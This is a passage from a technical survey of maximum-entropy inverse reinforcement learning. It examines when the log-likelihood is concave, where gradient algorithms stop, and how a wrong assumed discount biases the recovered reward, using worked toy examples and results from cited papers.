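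The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure doesn't prove that the log-likelihood is not concave. In Rust's case, however, Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2022) report in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* that the undiscounted log-likelihood is not concave for one of his groups of buses. Early stopping is one possible reason, since buses still running at the end may have only just reached a mileage range that the records hardly cover.

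The other possible reason is the small sample. For a finite sample, w(s) is the number of observed visits to s, and wP(s) is the number of arrivals that the transition probabilities predict. If the demonstrator could have reached a state but happened not to visit it, then w(s) = 0 and wP(s) is positive, which violates the condition whenever γ is positive. This happened in the gambling example of the previous section.

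Zeng, Hong and Garcia write the effect of such gaps as a separate error term, in which a gap at step t + 1 has weight γ^(t+1). A lower assumed discount therefore reduces this source of non-concavity too. They drop the error term and maximise what remains, which is a discounted version of the min-max objective and is concave for a linear reward. For rewards between 0 and C, they prove that at any given θ this objective is within

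(C/(1 − γ)) √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the population log-likelihood, with probability at least 1 − δ for n trajectories. With C = 1, 10,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.14 for γ = 0.9 and 1.36 for γ = 0.99. This limits the error in the height of the surface, which is not the same as the error in θ.

### Watching only the first choice

The two-step example with only opening moves is the simplest case of early stopping. States y and z receive weights of 0.607 and 0.393 from the first step but have no weight of their own, so the condition fails for any positive γ. As we saw earlier, θ = 1 and θ = −1 then fit equally well, and climbing the likelihood from a negative start leads to −1.

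Now suppose the learner follows a randomly chosen fraction q of the trajectories to the second choice. The weights on y and z become 0.607q and 0.393q, and the condition becomes q ≥ γ. (Observing every second choice but giving it a weight of q has the same effect on the population log-likelihood.) To see what happens at smaller values of q, write P(θ) = cosh θ / (1 + cosh θ) for the model's probability of a when γ = 1, and p = P(1) = 0.607 for the true probability. The slope of the log-likelihood is

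L′(θ) = [ p − P(θ) ] tanh θ + q p [ tanh 1 − tanh θ ].

The first term comes from the opening move and is zero at −1, 0 and 1. It is negative between −1 and 0, so it pushes gradient ascent towards −1. The second term comes from the choice in y and is positive everywhere below θ = 1. At q = 0.02, the first term still outweighs the second over part of the range, so there is a false maximum at about −0.86 and a local minimum at about −0.10. As q increases, these two points move towards each other and meet near −0.45 at q = 0.048. For larger q, the only stationary point is the true value.

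The log-likelihood is not yet concave at that point. Its curvature at θ = 0 is p − ½ − qp, which is positive for q below 0.176. Above that value, the curvature is negative everywhere. The table shows the same calculation for lower discounts, with the demonstrator and the learner using the same discount in each case.

| Discount γ | Condition guarantees concavity from | Log-likelihood is concave from | False maximum disappears at |
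|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q = 1 | q = 0.176 | q = 0.048 |
| 0.9 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.145 | q = 0.040 |
| 0.5 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.049 | q = 0.013 |

The condition is much stricter than necessary here because it leaves out the downward curvature that the first move contributes through the starting state. But no weaker requirement on q would work for every problem. Suppose γ = 1, both actions in z earn a known reward of 5, and the true θ is 10. The log-likelihood is then convex around θ = 0 unless the learner follows more than 99% of the trajectories.

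In the original example, a few complete trajectories are enough to remove the false maximum. Below the threshold, they still help a learner who tries several starting points. At q = 0.02, the log-likelihood per trajectory is 0.017 lower at the false maximum than at the true one. With 1,000 trajectories, the expected difference in total log-likelihood is therefore about 17, even though only about 12 of the demonstrators are observed choosing in y.

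### Filling in the missing end

A learner that has to draw conclusions while the demonstrator is still acting must work with a record that stops early. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem with weights γ^t and note that the loss may not be convex. Their gradient has the same structure as the formula for stopped records. The gradient of the term γ^T V_θ(s_T) is the expected discounted feature total after the last recorded step under the current model. Their algorithm estimates this total by continuing the demonstrator's trajectory with the learned policy. It then compares the completed trajectory with one that the learned policy generates from the beginning.

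Comparing the demonstrator's recorded steps with the same number of steps from the learned policy would be simpler, but it does not give the gradient of the likelihood. In the two-step example with only opening moves, neither a nor b has any of the feature, so the comparison is always zero and the learner never changes its starting guess.

The simpler method, which compares only the recorded steps, also did badly in Liu and Zhu's experiments. In one, a simulated running robot had to keep to a target speed, and the demonstrator scored −182. After one complete trajectory, their method scored −215 and the simpler one scored −548. On a stock-trading task, the demonstrator scored 403, their method 387 and the simpler one 192. These scores are returns of the learned policies, so they show that Liu and Zhu's method imitated the demonstrator better, but they do not measure how close the learned rewards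 were to the true ones.

Both versions also used a quadratic penalty that keeps θ near θ̄, a value learned from 50 related tasks. A strong enough penalty makes the objective concave. For the opening moves of the two-step example with γ = 1, a penalty of (λ/2)(θ − θ̄)² does this when λ exceeds 0.107. But the opening moves fit θ and −θ equally well, so the sign of the estimate then comes entirely from θ̄.

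### As the discount approaches 1

The concavity guarantee for weights γ^t holds for every γ below 1. But when a problem never ends, a discount close to 1 can make the log-likelihood surface very steep and sharply curved, and gradient ascent then needs small steps.

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, give an explicit bound. A mean-field game models a very large population in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others. The paper's rewards can depend on the situation in complicated ways but are still linear in their parameters, of which there may be infinitely many. With weights γ^t, the authors prove that every stationary point of the log-likelihood solves the corresponding maximum-entropy problem. They also prove that the gradient changes by at most

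K² (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)³

per unit of distance in the parameters, where K is the greatest length of the feature vector. The reciprocal of this number is a safe step size. With K = 1, the bound is 1,900 for γ = 0.9 and about 2 million for γ = 0.99. Some of the increase only reflects the larger total weight, since the weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ). After dividing by that total, the bound still grows about a hundredfold.

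The log-likelihood per step nevertheless has a well-behaved limit. In the long run the demonstrator spends a share μ(s) of its time in each state, so with equal weights the bracket in the condition is (1 − γ)μ(s) per step. As γ approaches 1, V_θ(s) grows without limit, but (1 − γ)V_θ(s) approaches a number g(θ) that is the same for every state, as long as the starting state has no lasting effect. This number is the highest long-run average of reward plus entropy bonus that any policy can achieve. The limit is therefore

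β L(θ) = (the demonstrator's average reward under θ) − g(θ), per step.

For a linear reward, this is again a linear function minus a convex one, so it is concave. For instance, if the two-step example restarts after every second choice, each pass takes two steps, so the log-likelihood per step is half the original and has the same single peak at θ = 1.

A concave function can still have flat directions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) show how to remove some of them for a linear reward. They minimise a convex function of the reward weights and two sets of numbers, each with one number per state. One set ensures that as many agents enter each state as leave it, and the other that the share of agents in each state matches the observed population. Adding the same constant to every number in either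 set doesn't change the function's value, so the function is flat in those two directions. They remove these directions by requiring each set to add up to zero. If both sets add up to zero at the start, gradient descent keeps them that way, so the algorithm needs no extra correction step.

Even with the constants fixed, the features and transition probabilities must differ enough between states and actions that no other direction is flat. Under this assumption, Alkır and colleagues prove that the function is strongly convex on every bounded region, meaning that its curvature there stays above some positive number. Gradient descent with a small constant step then converges linearly, with each step reducing the squared distance to the minimum by at least a fixed percentage.

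The assumption limits how many reward weights the data can determine. With n states and k actions, there are at most nk − 1 independent comparisons between state-action pairs, and the two sets of numbers use up 2(n − 1) of them. This leaves enough comparisons for at most n(k − 2) + 1 reward weights. With only two actions in each state, the result can cover just one weight.

Linear convergence also requires a minimum to exist. If the population is soft-optimal for a reward in the family, at the temperature of 1 that the method assumes, there is a minimum at the true weights. But Alkır and colleagues define their equilibrium without an entropy bonus. If every agent always takes the single best action, no finite weights reproduce the population's behaviour, and the weights diverge under gradient descent.

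## Where do working gradient algorithms stop?

With a linear reward and a soft-optimal demonstrator, suitably tuned gradient ascent on the population log-likelihood converges to a global maximum. Many practical methods use a different model of the demonstrator or represent the reward with a neural network, and most of their convergence theorems guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. The methods that are guaranteed to recover the reward itself require some prior knowledge of it, such as the reward of one action in each state.

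### Kinks from ordinary Q-values

In the early methods that apply a softmax to ordinary Q-values, a state's value is its largest Q-value, so this value, as a function of θ, has a kink wherever the best action changes.

In the two-step example, the ordinary value of y is |θ|. Suppose the demonstrator follows this model with θ = 1, so it picks a with probability 0.731 and then goes up with probability 0.881. As θ rises through zero, the slope of the log-likelihood jumps from 0.33 to 0.79. The choice in y contributes 0.557 on both sides, while the opening move contributes −0.231 on the left and +0.231 on the right. The opening move's contribution changes sign because the demonstrator's preference for a is evidence that y is valuable, and y gains value as θ moves away from zero in either direction. The slope of a concave function never increases, so this log-likelihood isn't concave.

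This likelihood has no false maximum, because its slope is positive everywhere below θ = 1 and negative above. The kink does more harm when many trajectories stop after the first choice. With soft values, a learner has to follow only 4.8% of the trajectories to the second choice to remove the false maximum at a negative θ. With ordinary values, it has to follow 41.5%, and if it follows only 20%, gradient ascent from a negative start ends near θ = −0.31.

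*Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) removes the kinks by replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation, such as

(1/k) log Σ exp(k Q(s, a)), summing over actions a,

which approaches the maximum as k grows. But smoothing doesn't make the problem convex in general, as the paper claims. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-step example follows the smoothed model with θ = 1. At k = 1 the approximation is the soft value, and the log-likelihood has curvature −0.5 at θ = 0. The curvature there becomes positive when k exceeds about 3.6, and at k = 10 it is about 1.45. The better the approximation to the maximum, the more sharply the log-likelihood bends upwards where the kink used to be.

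### Rewards that are not linear

For a soft-optimal model with any smooth reward, the gradient of the population log-likelihood compares two averages:

∇L(θ) = (1/β) ( E_demonstrator[ Σ γ^t ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_model[ Σ γ^t ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ).

This version weights step t by γ^t. With a linear reward, ∇r_θ is the feature vector, so a zero gradient means the feature totals match. With a non-linear reward, ∇r_θ depends on θ, and the gradient can also vanish because small changes in θ no longer change the reward.

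Suppose "up" in the two-step example earns θ³ − 3θ and "down" earns minus that amount. The true reward for "up" is 3, which corresponds to θ ≈ 2.10. Gradient ascent from θ = −2 with small steps stops at θ = −1, where "up" earns 2. The cubic has a local peak there, so a small change in θ in either direction lowers the reward for "up" and worsens the fit. Starting anywhere below θ = 1 leads to the same false maximum.

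The model at θ = −1 picks a with probability 0.790, whereas the demonstrator picks it with probability 0.910. More data would not move the false maximum, because it is a maximum of the population log-likelihood. The reward family includes the true reward, since every real number equals θ³ − 3θ for some θ. The log-likelihood is concave in the reward for "up", so the false maximum comes only from the way θ encodes that reward.

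The fit at the false maximum is worse by 0.062 per trajectory, or about 62 over 1,000 trajectories, so a learner who tries several starting points can easily identify the better peak. The step size also matters, since a first step from θ = −2 with α = 0.3 lands at 2.5, on the far side of the valley at θ = 1.

Neural networks can also create saddles. If the reward for "up" is θ₁θ₂, as in an earlier example, the gradient is zero at (0, 0) whatever the demonstrator does, because changing one weight has no effect while the other is zero. Gradient ascent started exactly there never moves. When the true product is 1, this point is a saddle because raising both weights together improves the fit, while raising one and lowering the other worsens it.

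### One policy step for each reward step

The exact gradient requires the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Computing this policy from scratch after every change in θ is expensive in large problems. Zeng and colleagues avoid this with a single loop that improves the policy once and then updates the reward once. In iteration k, the algorithm

1. computes the soft Q-values of the current policy πₖ under the reward θₖ,
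2. sets πₖ₊₁(a | s) proportional to the exponential of these Q-values, with the temperature at 1,
3. draws one trajectory from the demonstrations and one from πₖ₊₁, and
4. moves θ by α times the difference between their discounted sums of ∇r_θ.

The policy lags behind the reward, but the lag stays small if θ changes slowly. One round of policy improvement multiplies the largest error in the Q-values by at most γ. Each change in θ then adds new error by shifting the correct Q-values by up to a constant times the length of the change, divided by 1 − γ. If every reward step has length at most d, the error settles at no more than a constant times d/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, steps must therefore be a hundredth as long as at γ = 0.9 to give the same bound. Once θ stops changing, the error shrinks to zero, so the lag affects the path θ takes but not the set of points where the algorithm can stop.

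The theorem assumes that every policy's state distribution converges at a geometric rate, and that ∇r_θ is bounded and changes at a limited rate with θ. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with α proportional to 1/√K over K iterations, the average squared gradient across those iterations shrinks like 1/√K. The gradient's typical length therefore shrinks like K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many iterations.

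This guarantees only a small gradient, and the gradient is exactly zero at the false maximum in the cubic example. The cubic's slope is unbounded, but we could bound it by flattening the reward far from zero, without moving the false maximum. For a linear reward, the log-likelihood is concave, so a small gradient also implies a near-maximal likelihood if the parameters stay in a bounded region.

Even then, the estimated reward can have a large error when the gradient is small. Suppose gradient ascent in the original two-step example starts at 0 and stops when the slope falls to 0.01. It stops at 0.975 if the true θ is 1, but at 4.44 if the true θ is 5. A demonstrator with θ = 5 hardly ever errs, so the log-likelihood is almost flat well before its peak.

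In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced the exact policy step with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains neural networks towards a soft-optimal policy. They used one demonstrated trajectory for each of five simulated robots. The learned policy scored 4,984 on the four-legged "Ant", where the demonstrator scored 5,926, and 3,122 on the one-legged "Hopper", where the demonstrator scored 3,593. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly to predict the demonstrator's actions, scored 760 on Ant and 20 on Hopper.

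Those scores are returns, and a learner can match returns with the wrong reward. A transfer test examined the reward more directly. The learner inferred a state-only reward from one version of the Ant, and the researchers then used that reward to train a disabled version. The disabled Ant scored 188, compared with 320 when trained on the true reward. Two competing methods scored 130 and 156. The learned reward was therefore useful after the dynamics changed, but the shortfall from 320 could come from errors in the reward, failures in the new training run, or both.

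### When the learner also estimates the transitions

The single-loop algorithm samples trajectories from its own policy, which requires access to the environment. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, extend it to a fixed data set. Their method first estimates the transition probabilities, P̂, from recorded transitions. The learner then plans with P̂, with a penalty on actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

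If the demonstrator acts in the real world and the learner plans in the estimated one, the soft values no longer cancel exactly along a trajectory. The log-likelihood therefore splits into an error term and a surrogate,

L̂(θ) = E_demonstrator[ Σ γ^t ( r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + U(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] − E[ V_θ(s₀) ],

where U is the uncertainty penalty and V_θ is the soft value in the estimated world. The algorithm climbs L̂ with the same alternating updates as before. The error term is at most γC/(1 − γ) times the average mismatch between P and P̂ on the demonstrator's own states and actions, where C depends on the size of the soft values.

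For a general reward, the theorem again guarantees only a small gradient, this time of L̂, plus an error from approximating the Q-values. For a linear reward, the authors prove that every stationary point of L̂ is a global maximum of L̂, and that its true log-likelihood is within ε of the best possible given enough recorded transitions. The surrogate L̂ is concave in this case, because the argument for the exact model works with whichever transition probabilities the learner uses. The authors say that it isn't concave even for a linear reward, and use a saddle-point argument instead.

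If the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some θ* in the estimated, penalised world, the guarantee also means that the learned policy is close to the demonstrator's, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most (1 − γ)ε between their choice probabilities. The guarantee doesn't extend to the reward, because potential shaping can change the reward without changing the policy.

The required number of transitions grows like C²/(1 − γ)². Since soft values can also grow like 1/(1 − γ), raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 can multiply the requirement by about ten thousand. The theorem needs data only on states and actions that the demonstrator visits, but a soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability, so this includes every action in every state it can reach.

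The surrogate can also be more sensitive than the likelihood to errors in the transition model. Suppose the learner in the two-step example wrongly assumes that a leads to y only 90% of the time and to z otherwise. With unlimited demonstrations, no penalty and γ = 1, the log-likelihood peaks at θ = 1.02, close to the truth, while the surrogate peaks at 1.16. Maximizing the surrogate matches the demonstrator's feature totals under a model where y is harder to reach, so the fitted reward makes y more attractive. The likelihood also uses the choice in y directly, and that choice doesn't depend on how the demonstrator got there.

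The experiments used 5,000 expert demonstrations on simulated robots and separate data sets of transitions. With a data set that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, the learned policy for a running robot scored 11,231, compared with 4,472 for behavioural cloning and 12,175 for the demonstrator. With transitions from mediocre behaviour only, the method scored 2,453 on Hopper, below behavioural cloning's 2,801. To test the rewards, Zeng and colleagues used rewards learned on one data set to label another, then trained new policies on the labelled data. These policies did about as well as policies learned directly, but this test also compares only returns.

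### Very wide networks

A network with enough hidden units can behave almost like a linear function of its weights near their starting values. Zhang and colleagues use this property to extend the global guarantee from linear rewards to neural networks. Their reward network has m hidden units and the form

r_θ(x) = (1/m) Σ bⱼ max(0, θⱼ · x), summing over units j,

where x is a vector of length 1 that describes the state and action. The signs bⱼ are +1 or −1 and stay fixed, while the algorithm trains the weights θⱼ. A second network of the same form estimates the soft Q-values. Each iteration makes one update to the Q-network, recomputes the policy and takes one gradient step on the reward.

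They prove that the average squared gradient shrinks like K^(−1/8), down to an error that depends on the network's width m and decreases no faster than m^(−1/4). They also prove that, for a fixed policy, the max-min form of the objective is concave in θ up to an error of order m^(−1/2). From this they conclude that the algorithm approaches a global maximum as the network widens. A corollary bounds the shortfall in log-likelihood when the demonstrations are finite. Although the corollary assumes that the learner knows the reward of an action, it does not bound the error in the reward.

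For wide networks, the theorem doesn't show that training has improved the fit, because an untrained network already satisfies the bound on the gradient, up to constants. The factor 1/m means that each unit's weights affect the reward at a rate of at most 1/m, so the full gradient of the reward has length at most 1/√m. The squared length of the log-likelihood's gradient is then at most 4/((1 − γ)²m). With γ = 0.9 and a million units, this limit is 0.0004, well below m^(−1/4), which is about 0.03.

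The same 1/m factor limits what the network can learn near its starting point. If the weights move a total distance R, the reward for any state and action changes by at most R/√m. In a network with 10,000 units, moving the weights a distance of 10 changes the reward by at most 0.1, while the two-step example needs a reward of 1. As m grows, the reward within any fixed distance of the starting weights becomes nearly constant as well as nearly linear. A factor of 1/√m would avoid this particular problem, but the proofs would need different bounds.

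The experiments used much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and soft actor-critic for the policy. With one demonstration per task, the learned policy scored 5,075 on the running robot, compared with 5,098 for the demonstrator, and 5,182 on a walking robot, compared with 5,344. Zhang and colleagues report these returns as evidence of successful imitation, but they did not compare the learned rewards with the true ones.

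### Updates that never lower the likelihood

A gradient step can overshoot and make the fit worse. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* proposes to prevent this by maximising a lower bound on the log-likelihood that equals it at the current parameter. If the new parameter raises the bound, it must raise the log-likelihood by at least as much.

The bound starts from the difference between the demonstrator's return and the current policy's return, with the policy held fixed while the reward changes. The method then subtracts Cε, where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state and action, and

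C = 2A/(1 − γ)² + [ (5 − γ)AR + (2 + γ − γ²)A log A ] / (1 − γ)⁴.

Here A is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. The paper proves that the log-likelihood never falls if the learner repeatedly maximises this bound and computes each policy exactly.

With this C, however, the parameter never moves to a different reward. Changing every reward by at most ε changes each policy's discounted return by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the difference between two returns can improve by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The penalty is larger than that for every γ, so the best choice is always to keep the current reward, and the likelihood stays constant. With two actions, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the possible gain is 20ε and the penalty is about 111,000ε.

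Zeng and colleagues show that, under the assumptions they made for their single loop, the gradient of the log-likelihood changes by at most some constant M per unit of distance. Any exact gradient step with step size α below 2/M therefore increases the log-likelihood unless the gradient is already zero. In the linear two-step example, M is 0.5, so any step size below 4 works. In the cubic example, small enough steps improve the fit at every iteration but still lead from −2 to the false maximum at −1.

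The paper notes that C is often too large, so its practical version, proximal inverse reward optimization, uses an adjustable coefficient instead. It also measures the change in reward on sampled states and actions, and trains the policy approximately. These changes let the reward move but remove the guarantee.

The practical version scored 5,967 on Ant, slightly above the demonstrator's 5,926. On harder tasks it was the best method tested but fell far short of the demonstrator, scoring 254 against 1,063 on a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen. The main results are returns, but for one small grid world the paper also shows the learned state-only reward beside the true reward, which is the negative distance to a goal, and finds the two highly consistent. The figures it gives for this test are cumulative rewards, −8.48 for the learner and −9.24 for the demonstrator, which don't measure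 the error in the learned reward.

### Differentiating through the trained policy

The formula for ∇L holds at the exact soft-optimal policy. In practice the policy is a network with its own parameters ψ. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward update on how the trained ψ would shift if the reward changed.

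Suppose ψ minimises a policy loss, the negative of expected reward plus entropy bonus. At the minimum the loss has zero gradient in ψ. If θ changes, ψ has to change too, to keep that gradient at zero, and differentiating this condition gives

dψ/dθ = −H⁻¹M,

where H is the Hessian of the policy loss in ψ, and M is the table of its mixed derivatives in ψ and θ. Multiplying this by the gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood in ψ gives the hypergradient, the slope of the fit with respect to the reward parameter.

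Most of the computational burden comes from the Hessian H, which has 100 million entries for a policy network with 10,000 parameters. Sevriukov and colleagues prove that H equals the temperature times the policy's Fisher information, with steps weighted by γ^t. A learner can estimate this matrix from the gradients of its action log-probabilities. They then compress it into a sketch that keeps only its main directions. With a sketch of size 50, the learner would store roughly 500,000 numbers.

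Their proof assumes that the policy produces each path with probability exactly proportional to the environment's part of that path's probability times exp(total reward/β). They represent discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the path ends after each step. Comparing a path that ends now with the same path continued for one more step shows that the extra action must have log π(a | s) = r(s, a)/β. Taken literally, the assumption therefore holds only if the reward from the second step on equals β log π, the log-probability reward from earlier.

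Fortunately, the identity needs much less. If the policy network can represent the soft-optimal policy, the amount by which any policy's loss exceeds the minimum is

β E_policy[ Σ γ^t KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_θ(· | sₜ) ) ].

Near the minimum, each divergence is half a quadratic form in the change in ψ, whose coefficients are the Fisher information for that state. The Hessian is therefore β times the discounted Fisher information for any reward.

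On a fixed data set with random transitions, an exact hypergradient is the gradient of the likelihood of the recorded actions. The single-loop method instead follows the min-max gradient if the reward is linear. The hypergradient method therefore has the precision of maximum likelihood, but it also risks stopping at a false maximum when the sample is small.

The algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Fisher matrix so it can solve the equations when there is little information in some directions. With unlimited data and a correct model, the true reward remains a stopping point because the gradient of the log-likelihood in ψ is zero there. When no reward in the family fits perfectly, this adjustment can move the stopping point away from the maximum of the likelihood.

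The identity reduces the computation needed to find the slope, but following an accurate slope still leads to −1 in the cubic example. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and on a linear control problem, Sevriukov and colleagues report competitive policy performance and strong reward-ranking quality. Ranking tests the reward more directly than return does, but it doesn't test the reward's size. In the two-step example, any positive θ ranks "up" above "down".

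### Fitting Q-values instead of rewards

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, let the network represent Q-values and derive the reward afterwards. They assume that the learner knows the reward of an anchor action a₀ in each state. With temperature 1, their method minimises

E[ −log π_Q(a | s) ] + E[ 1{a = a₀} ( r(s, a₀) + γ E[V_Q(s′) | s, a₀] − Q(s, a₀) )² ].

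V_Q is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, and π_Q is the softmax policy they define. The factor 1{a = a₀} is 1 when the demonstrator took the anchor action and 0 otherwise.

The likelihood term depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state, so it determines the policy but not the overall level of Q in each state. The squared term fixes these levels by requiring the anchor action to satisfy the recursion for Q. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true Q-function minimises both terms at once, and it is the only function that does so on the states the demonstrator can reach. The reward of any non-anchor action is then Q(s, a) − γ E[V_Q(s′) | s, a].

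The expectation inside the square is unknown. Replacing it with the value of the one observed next state would add γ² times the variance of V_Q(s′) to the loss, which would bias learning towards Q-functions whose values vary too little across next states. Kang and colleagues train a second network to predict V_Q(s′) from the state and action, and subtract γ² times the network's squared error to cancel this variance. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between improving this prediction and taking a gradient step on the Q-network. It never estimates transition probabilities, and it doesn't need the second network when transitions are deterministic.

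The loss isn't convex, so the convergence proof uses a weaker property. A function g with minimum value g* satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition if, for some c > 0,

½ ‖∇g(θ)‖² ≥ c ( g(θ) − g* ) everywhere in the region.

The gradient can then be zero only where the loss is at its minimum, and it must be large wherever the loss is far above that minimum. With a suitable step size, each step of gradient descent reduces the gap between the loss and its minimum by at least a fixed fraction. The region can contain more than one minimum, and they need not form a straight line.

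For the reward θ₁θ₂ with a true product of 1, the log-likelihood isn't concave near the curved ridge θ₁θ₂ = 1, but its negative satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition there, because moving at least one of the weights always changes the product. The condition fails in any region that includes the saddle at (0, 0). In the cubic example, it fails at θ = −1, where the gradient is zero but the log-likelihood is 0.062 below its maximum.

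Kang and colleagues derive the condition from an assumption about the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights. They assume that changing the weights can adjust the Q-values at all the states and actions in the data independently, and at a rate bounded away from zero. Then, if the loss has a nonzero gradient with respect to any of these Q-values, it also has a nonzero gradient with respect to the weights. They show that sufficiently wide smooth networks satisfy the assumption with high probability.

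The assumption that the network can adjust every Q-value independently requires at least as many weights as distinct Q-values in the data. If no state occurs twice in the data, as can happen with continuous states, such a network fits best by pushing the probability of each recorded action toward 1. This requires ever larger differences between Q-values, so the likelihood term has no minimum at finite Q-values, but the theorem assumes a minimum within a bounded region. The theorem therefore suits problems where the same states recur with different choices.

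Under this assumption, and if the network class contains the true Q-function, the gap in the empirical objective after T iterations is at most of order 1/T. With a further bound that links the loss to the error in Q, the root-mean-square error in the Q-values is of order N^(−1/2) for N samples plus, at best, T^(−1/4). This guarantee extends to the reward, which is computed from the Q-values and the predicted next values. It weights each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits it.

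Kang and colleagues measured that error directly in a simulated version of the bus-engine problem with γ = 0.95, where maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage and a new engine costs 5. They averaged each method's percentage error in the reward over the states and actions that occurred in the data.

| Trajectories | Rust, transitions known | Zeng and colleagues, transitions known | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
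|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.62% | 3.44% | 114% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.64% | 0.52% | 113% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.43% | 0.12% | 119% | 46% |

Rust's nested method and likelihood ascent were also given the linear form of the reward, yet GLADIUS matched or beat them. This is partly because the score gives more weight to mileages that are common in the data, and GLADIUS was very accurate at the low mileages that make up most of it. In one run with 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS estimated the reward for keeping an engine at mileage 10 as −9.36, while likelihood ascent estimated −10.13 and the true value was −10. That mileage never occurred in the data, so the error did not affect the score.

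IQ-Learn fits a Q-function by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state and action, and its Q-values need not satisfy the recursion. Behavioural cloning minimises only the likelihood term, so the levels of its Q-values are arbitrary. Both methods have large reward errors in the table, but on CartPole both reproduced 100% of the demonstrator's return, as did GLADIUS. The table and CartPole results come from different tasks, but the contrast shows why high returns in the other papers are weak evidence that their algorithms found the reward.

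A harder test added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state. With 1,000 trajectories, the error of GLADIUS rose to 11%. The network had two hidden layers of ten units and about 1,150 weights, while the training data contained about 80,000 distinct states with two Q-values each. The network couldn't adjust all these Q-values independently, so the theorem's assumption can't have held. The method still found a fairly accurate reward, which suggests that the assumption is stricter than necessary in this problem.

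### Fitting the policy first

A learner can also fit the behaviour separately from estimating the reward. Economists have done this since Hotz and Miller (1993). As Kang and colleagues recount, Hotz and Miller estimated choice probabilities and transitions first, then used them to estimate the reward without repeatedly solving the decision problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this separation to general machine-learning models.

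The first stage trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions. The second chooses the compatible reward whose weighted average over actions in each state equals a known value g(s). Averaging the formula for compatible rewards with the weights w(a | s) gives

v(s) = g(s) − β Σ w(a | s) log π(a | s) + γ Σ w(a | s) E[v(s′) | s, a], summing over actions a.

The learner starts with a guess for v, uses regression to predict its value at the next state, and substitutes the prediction into the right-hand side to get a better guess. Apart from regression error, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Removing 99% of the initial error takes up to 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99.

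This procedure doesn't maximize a likelihood over θ, so the trap in the cubic example can't arise. Training the classifier may still be a non-convex problem if the classifier is a neural network. If both stages succeed and the known averages are right, the procedure recovers the reward itself, not just a matching policy.

The method loses precision when the learner knows more about the reward's form than the second stage uses. Suppose 100 trajectories in the two-step example include 52 of "a, then up", 4 of "a, then down" and 44 that begin with b, split evenly between the actions in z. The learner knows the true rewards of b, "down" and one action in z. Using observed frequencies as its classifier, it infers rewards of 1.56 for "up" and −0.70 for a, where the true values are 1 and 0. The sample has fewer cases of "a, then down" than the expected seven or so, which leads the learner to overestimate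 the value of y and therefore underestimate the reward of a.

Maximum likelihood with the single parameter θ gives 1.05 from the same data. Using one parameter forces a and b to earn the same and "down" to earn the opposite of "up", so the opening moves help to correct the chance shortage of "down". A learner who trusts these restrictions can impose them after the second stage by choosing the θ whose rewards are closest to the estimates. For a linear reward this is an ordinary least-squares problem with no false minima, although the precision of the resulting θ depends on how the learner weights the estimates.

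## What reward comes out when the assumed discount is wrong?

In this section, γ is the demonstrator's discount and γ̂ is the discount the learner assumes. When γ̂ ≠ γ, the true reward is generally no longer a stationary point of the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood can still be concave, in which case gradient ascent reliably reaches a single peak at the wrong reward. Whether the learner can detect the error depends on how flexible the reward is.

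### Why the gradient no longer vanishes

With the right discount, the expected gradient is zero at θ* because the demonstrator's actions follow the model's own probabilities in every state. With the wrong discount, the model at θ* has different probabilities. The expected gradient from one visit to state s is then

(1/β) Σ [ π(a | s) − π̂(a | s) ] ∇Q̂(s, a), summing over actions a,

where π is the demonstrator's policy, and π̂ and Q̂ are the model's policy and soft Q-values at θ* under γ̂. These contributions can cancel across states by coincidence, but nothing forces them to.

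Suppose the learner in the two-step example assumes γ̂ = 0.5 when the demonstrator's discount is 1. At the true value, θ = 1, the model picks a with probability 0.554, but the demonstrator picks it with probability 0.607. The log-likelihood has a slope of 0.020 there, so gradient ascent moves past the true value and stops at θ = 1.075. There, the model picks a with probability 0.561 and goes up with probability 0.896, compared with the demonstrator's 0.881. The larger θ partly accounts for the demonstrator's preference for a, but it overstates the preference for "up".

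The records are complete and every step has equal weight, so this log-likelihood meets the previous section's condition for concavity, which doesn't involve the demonstrator's discount. Maximizing the log-likelihood from any starting point gives the estimate 1.075.

A wrong discount doesn't always move the peak of the log-likelihood. As we saw, the equally weighted log-likelihood still peaks at θ = 1 when the learner assumes γ̂ = 0, although the model predicts a with probability 0.5 instead of 0.607.

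### One choice with a delay

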